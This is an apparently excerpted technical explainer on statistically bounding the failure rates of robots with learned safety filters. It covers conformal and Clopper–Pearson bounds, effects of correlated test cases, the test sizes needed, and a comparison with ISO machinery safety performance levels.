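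### From a count to a bound

Suppose k of N test episodes were unsafe, and the robot is about to start another. If all N + 1 episodes are exchangeable and K of them are unsafe in total, the new one is unsafe with probability K/(N + 1). The new episode adds at most one failure to the k in the test, so K ≤ k + 1. Averaging over possible test sets gives

P(new episode is unsafe) ≤ average of (k + 1)/(N + 1).

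For PSS, (k + 1)/(N + 1) is 2/151, or 1.3%.

Tabbara and colleagues reach the same expression through split conformal prediction, using the smallest safety margin along each trajectory as the score. They set the miss rate to (k + 1)/(N + 1) after counting k failures in N episodes, but conformal prediction requires a miss rate fixed in advance. The bound therefore holds on average over test sets but can be too low for a particular one. If a robot's true failure rate is 2%, about one in five tests of 150 episodes will have at most one failure, which gives a bound of 1.3% or less.

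For a fixed test set, their theorem gives the probability of a safe episode a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution, the same family as for the coverage of a fixed threshold. But a finished robot has a single true failure rate, so the distribution is most useful for finding a confidence limit. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) prove such a limit directly in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*. Their limit is the largest failure rate q at which a test would still have k or fewer failures with probability at least ε. In repeated tests, it falls below the true failure rate at most a fraction ε of the time. This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, and it equals one minus the ε quantile of the Beta distribution.

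For one failure in 150 episodes and ε = 5%, the limit solves

(1 − q)^150 + 150q(1 − q)^149 = 0.05,

which gives q = 3.1%. The calculation needs independent episodes from the same distribution as future ones.

Vincent and colleagues tested their limit on a simulated four-legged robot that failed if its body left a set height range. They computed the limit 1,000 times at 80% confidence, each time from 100 new runs. The limit was at or above the true failure rate in at least 80% of cases, as the theorem guarantees.

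### Five filters with the same miss rate

Tabbara and colleagues' filter switches to a cautious policy when a conformal lower bound on a learned safety value reaches zero. They tested it on a simulated car that had to overtake another vehicle without hitting oncoming traffic or leaving the road. They trained five versions that differed only in the random starting values of their neural networks, and calibrated each on 10,000 states for a miss rate of 6% per step.

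Without a filter, the car had a violation in 23 of 50 drives. With the five filters, it had one in 4, 11, 1, 2 and 3 drives, respectively. The difference between 1 and 11 is unlikely to be due to chance, so filters with the same nominal coverage per step can differ greatly in safety per episode.

The worst filter also had the largest conformal correction, so it was the quickest to switch to its cautious policy. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that switching early caused the problem. They had trained the cautious policies mostly on states where the ordinary controller was about to become unsafe, and switching earlier put the car in states that were rare in their training data. The conformal bound could not prevent the problem, because closed-loop shift affects the bound too.

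They also combined the five versions into an ensemble. It switches only when all five classify the next state as unsafe, and then follows the policy of whichever version has the highest lower bound. The ensemble had two violations in 50 drives, close to the best single version even though it included the worst one. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 12.1% for two violations in 50 drives and 9.1% for one, so the test is too small to rank the ensemble against the best single version.

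The 9.1% limit is too low for an engineer who picks the best of five filters after seeing the results. Vincent and colleagues give the example of 100 identical controllers, where the one with the lowest bound was just lucky. Their correction replaces ε with 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/5) for each of five candidates, which raises the limit for the best filter to about 12.5%. When they chose among 20 plans for a simulated robot hand turning an egg, the uncorrected bounds on the plans' cost did not hold with the stated confidence, but the corrected ones did.

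### Why 150 episodes can count as 30

The 3.1% limit for PSS assumes 150 independent episodes, but the benchmark has only 30 physical cases, each run from five starting poses. If the model wrongly predicts how a fixture is attached from one pose, it may well make the same error from all five.

Suppose PSS always gets 5% of all physical cases wrong, whatever the starting pose. The probability that a benchmark of 30 random cases contains none of them is 0.95^30, or 21%. With 150 separately drawn cases, it would be 0.05%. Extra poses help reveal failures that depend on where the robot starts, but not failures on cases that the benchmark lacks.

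A cautious analysis therefore counts cases. One of the 30 cases had a failure, so the 95% upper limit on the share of cases that fail from at least one of the five poses is 14.9%. The average failure rate over poses cannot exceed that share, so the 14.9% limit also holds for it, however strongly the poses depend on one another. The bound on average also rises, from 1.3% to 3.9%. The failing case was unsafe from one of its five poses, so it counts as 0.2 failures, and the bound is (0.2 + 1)/31.

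Kim and colleagues account for this grouping by computing their confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 30 cases from the benchmark with replacement and keeps each case's five poses together. But the bootstrap can only repeat failures that are already in the data. With one failing case, a standard 95% bootstrap interval for the safe-episode rate runs from 98% to 100%. With no failing cases, the interval would have zero width, even if only three cases had been tested.

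These limits apply to a real building only if its hazards resemble those in the benchmark, because a different mix of cases could have a different failure rate.

### The floor at 1/(n + 1)

Even if none of N test episodes fail, the bound on the average failure rate is still 1/(N + 1). Split conformal prediction has the same limit, because with n calibration examples its threshold is infinite for any miss rate below 1/(n + 1). For PSS, which has 1,000 calibration trajectories, the lowest miss rate a user can usefully request is about 0.1%. Below that, the predicted danger area would cover the whole floor plan and leave the robot nowhere to go.

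A better score cannot remove this floor. Suppose exactly one of N + 1 exchangeable episodes is unsafe. The unsafe episode is the future one with probability 1/(N + 1), and in that case all N test episodes are safe. A method that assumes only exchangeability cannot rule out this case.

To have 95% confidence in a failure rate of at most p, an engineer needs more episodes than this floor. The probability that a robot with failure rate p completes N independent episodes without a failure is (1 − p)^N. This probability must be at most 0.05, so N must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p. The table gives the smallest possible tests, in which every episode is safe.

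| Failure rate to support | Episodes for the bound on average | Episodes for 95% confidence | Robot time for 95% confidence at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 21 days |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 | 208 days |

A robot that just meets the target will almost certainly fail such a test. Even a robot with a true failure rate of one in 20,000, half the target in the last row, has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 episodes without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, its failure rate must be about one in 584,000. Allowing one failure raises the required number of episodes to about 47,000.

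Simulation makes it practical to run this many episodes, but the limit then applies to the simulated robot. Vincent and colleagues at first assume that the simulator reproduces the real distribution exactly, which they concede never holds in practice. If the real failure rate could exceed the simulated one by up to some amount, they add that amount to the limit. With a possible difference of one percentage point, no number of simulated episodes can bring the limit below 1%. The engineer needs real episodes to justify a smaller allowance.

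A robot with a low average failure rate can still fail every time from some starting positions. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, seek a guarantee that holds separately for most individual states. They argue that extending such guarantees to many steps is generally infeasible without prior knowledge, such as a limit on how abruptly the robot's behaviour can change between nearby states. Their method therefore certifies one step at a time.

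### Comparison with industrial machinery

Manufacturers of industrial machines work with much lower failure rates. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades each safety function of a machine's control system, such as stopping when someone interrupts a light curtain, from performance level (PL) a to e. IFA, a German institute for occupational safety, lists the range of dangerous failures per hour for each level (IFA, 2017). The last column below shows the result of the 95% calculation for the upper end of each range, assuming a constant failure rate.

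| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed to support it by testing |
|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 (3.4 years) |
| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million (114 years) |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (342 years) |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, assigns a default performance level (PL) to each safety function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives the defaults as PL d for a protective stop and for limiting the robot to a reduced speed, and PL c for an emergency stop. Designers may choose another level if a more detailed risk assessment supports it. Very weak robots, called Class I, usually need only PL b. Freda and Pera (2025) explain that the class depends on what the arm could do without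 its safety functions, so a filter that slows a powerful arm does not put it in Class I.

A 5% chance of failure per ten-minute episode, at six episodes an hour, is about 0.3 failures per hour, which is 300,000 times the upper end of PL d. Even one failure in 10,000 episodes would be 0.0006 failures per hour, six times the upper end of PL a.

But the two figures measure different things. A dangerous failure under ISO 13849-1 is the loss of a safety function, such as when a relay sticks, and it injures someone only if the machine needs that function before anyone repairs it. An unsafe episode is the harmful event itself, such as a collision or a cup passing over a laptop. The required level also depends on how badly someone could be hurt, how often people are exposed and whether they can get out of the way. Preventing a spill on a keyboard would not require nearly so high a level as the light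 curtain on a paper-cutting guillotine, which needs PL e because the operator's hands are constantly near the blade.

The hourly figure also covers mainly random hardware failures. IFA distinguishes these from systematic failures, which engineers can eliminate only by changing, for example, the design, the manufacturing process or the documentation. The standard addresses systematic failures through requirements on how engineers specify, write and check the system. If an extractor consistently mistakes a certain laptop for a tray, that is a systematic failure, so the extractor's miss rate does not fit naturally into the hourly figure. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) notes that the standard's software section has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence either.

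Engineers establish PL d for a light curtain by calculation, not by running it for 342 years. They calculate the failure rate of each subsystem from the reliability of its components, the use of redundant channels and the share of faults that self-tests detect, and then add up the rates. This is another form of composition with the same problem of dependence, since overheating can disable two redundant channels at once. The standard therefore requires measures against common causes of failure in designs with redundant channels. A comparable calculation for a vision-language model would need failure data that stay valid from one kitchen to the next, which nobody has yet.

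ISO 10218 does not cover the kitchen robot, because the scope of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes household products and service robots. The comparison still suggests how to divide the work in robots that could injure people. Conventional safety functions can limit speed and force whatever the extractor does, while the learned filter handles hazards that those functions cannot recognise.

### What a whole-robot test gains and loses

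Testing complete episodes captures every cause of failure that occurs in them, from a missed laptop to a slipping foot, whereas a bound on misses covers only the extractor's errors. Testing the finished robot also avoids closed-loop shift, because the test episodes already include the effects of its filter. For a target of 5%, a small laboratory can feasibly run the 59 episodes required, all of which must be safe, provided they are drawn independently from the conditions in which the robot will work.

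An engineer who knows only that one episode in 150 was unsafe cannot tell whether to improve the vision-language model, the braking or the walking controller. Recording the episodes and labelling their queries lets the engineer count the unsafe episodes with and without a miss, and so estimate both terms of the composition inequality from the same test. With a single failure, though, the engineer still has only one example to learn from.

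The result also applies only to the version tested. If the prompt, the filter gain or the vision-language model changes, the engineer must start counting episodes again. By contrast, the calibration over all camera positions in a room stays valid when only the planner changes.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an unsafe version will pass. Suppose an engineer requires 59 safe episodes in a row, and changes the prompt and starts again after every failed test. If none of the changes helps and the true failure rate stays at 5%, each version passes with probability 4.8%, and the chance that at least one of 14 versions passes is about 50%. An engineer who plans for up to 14 versions can restore the 95% confidence by requiring 110 safe episodes from each.
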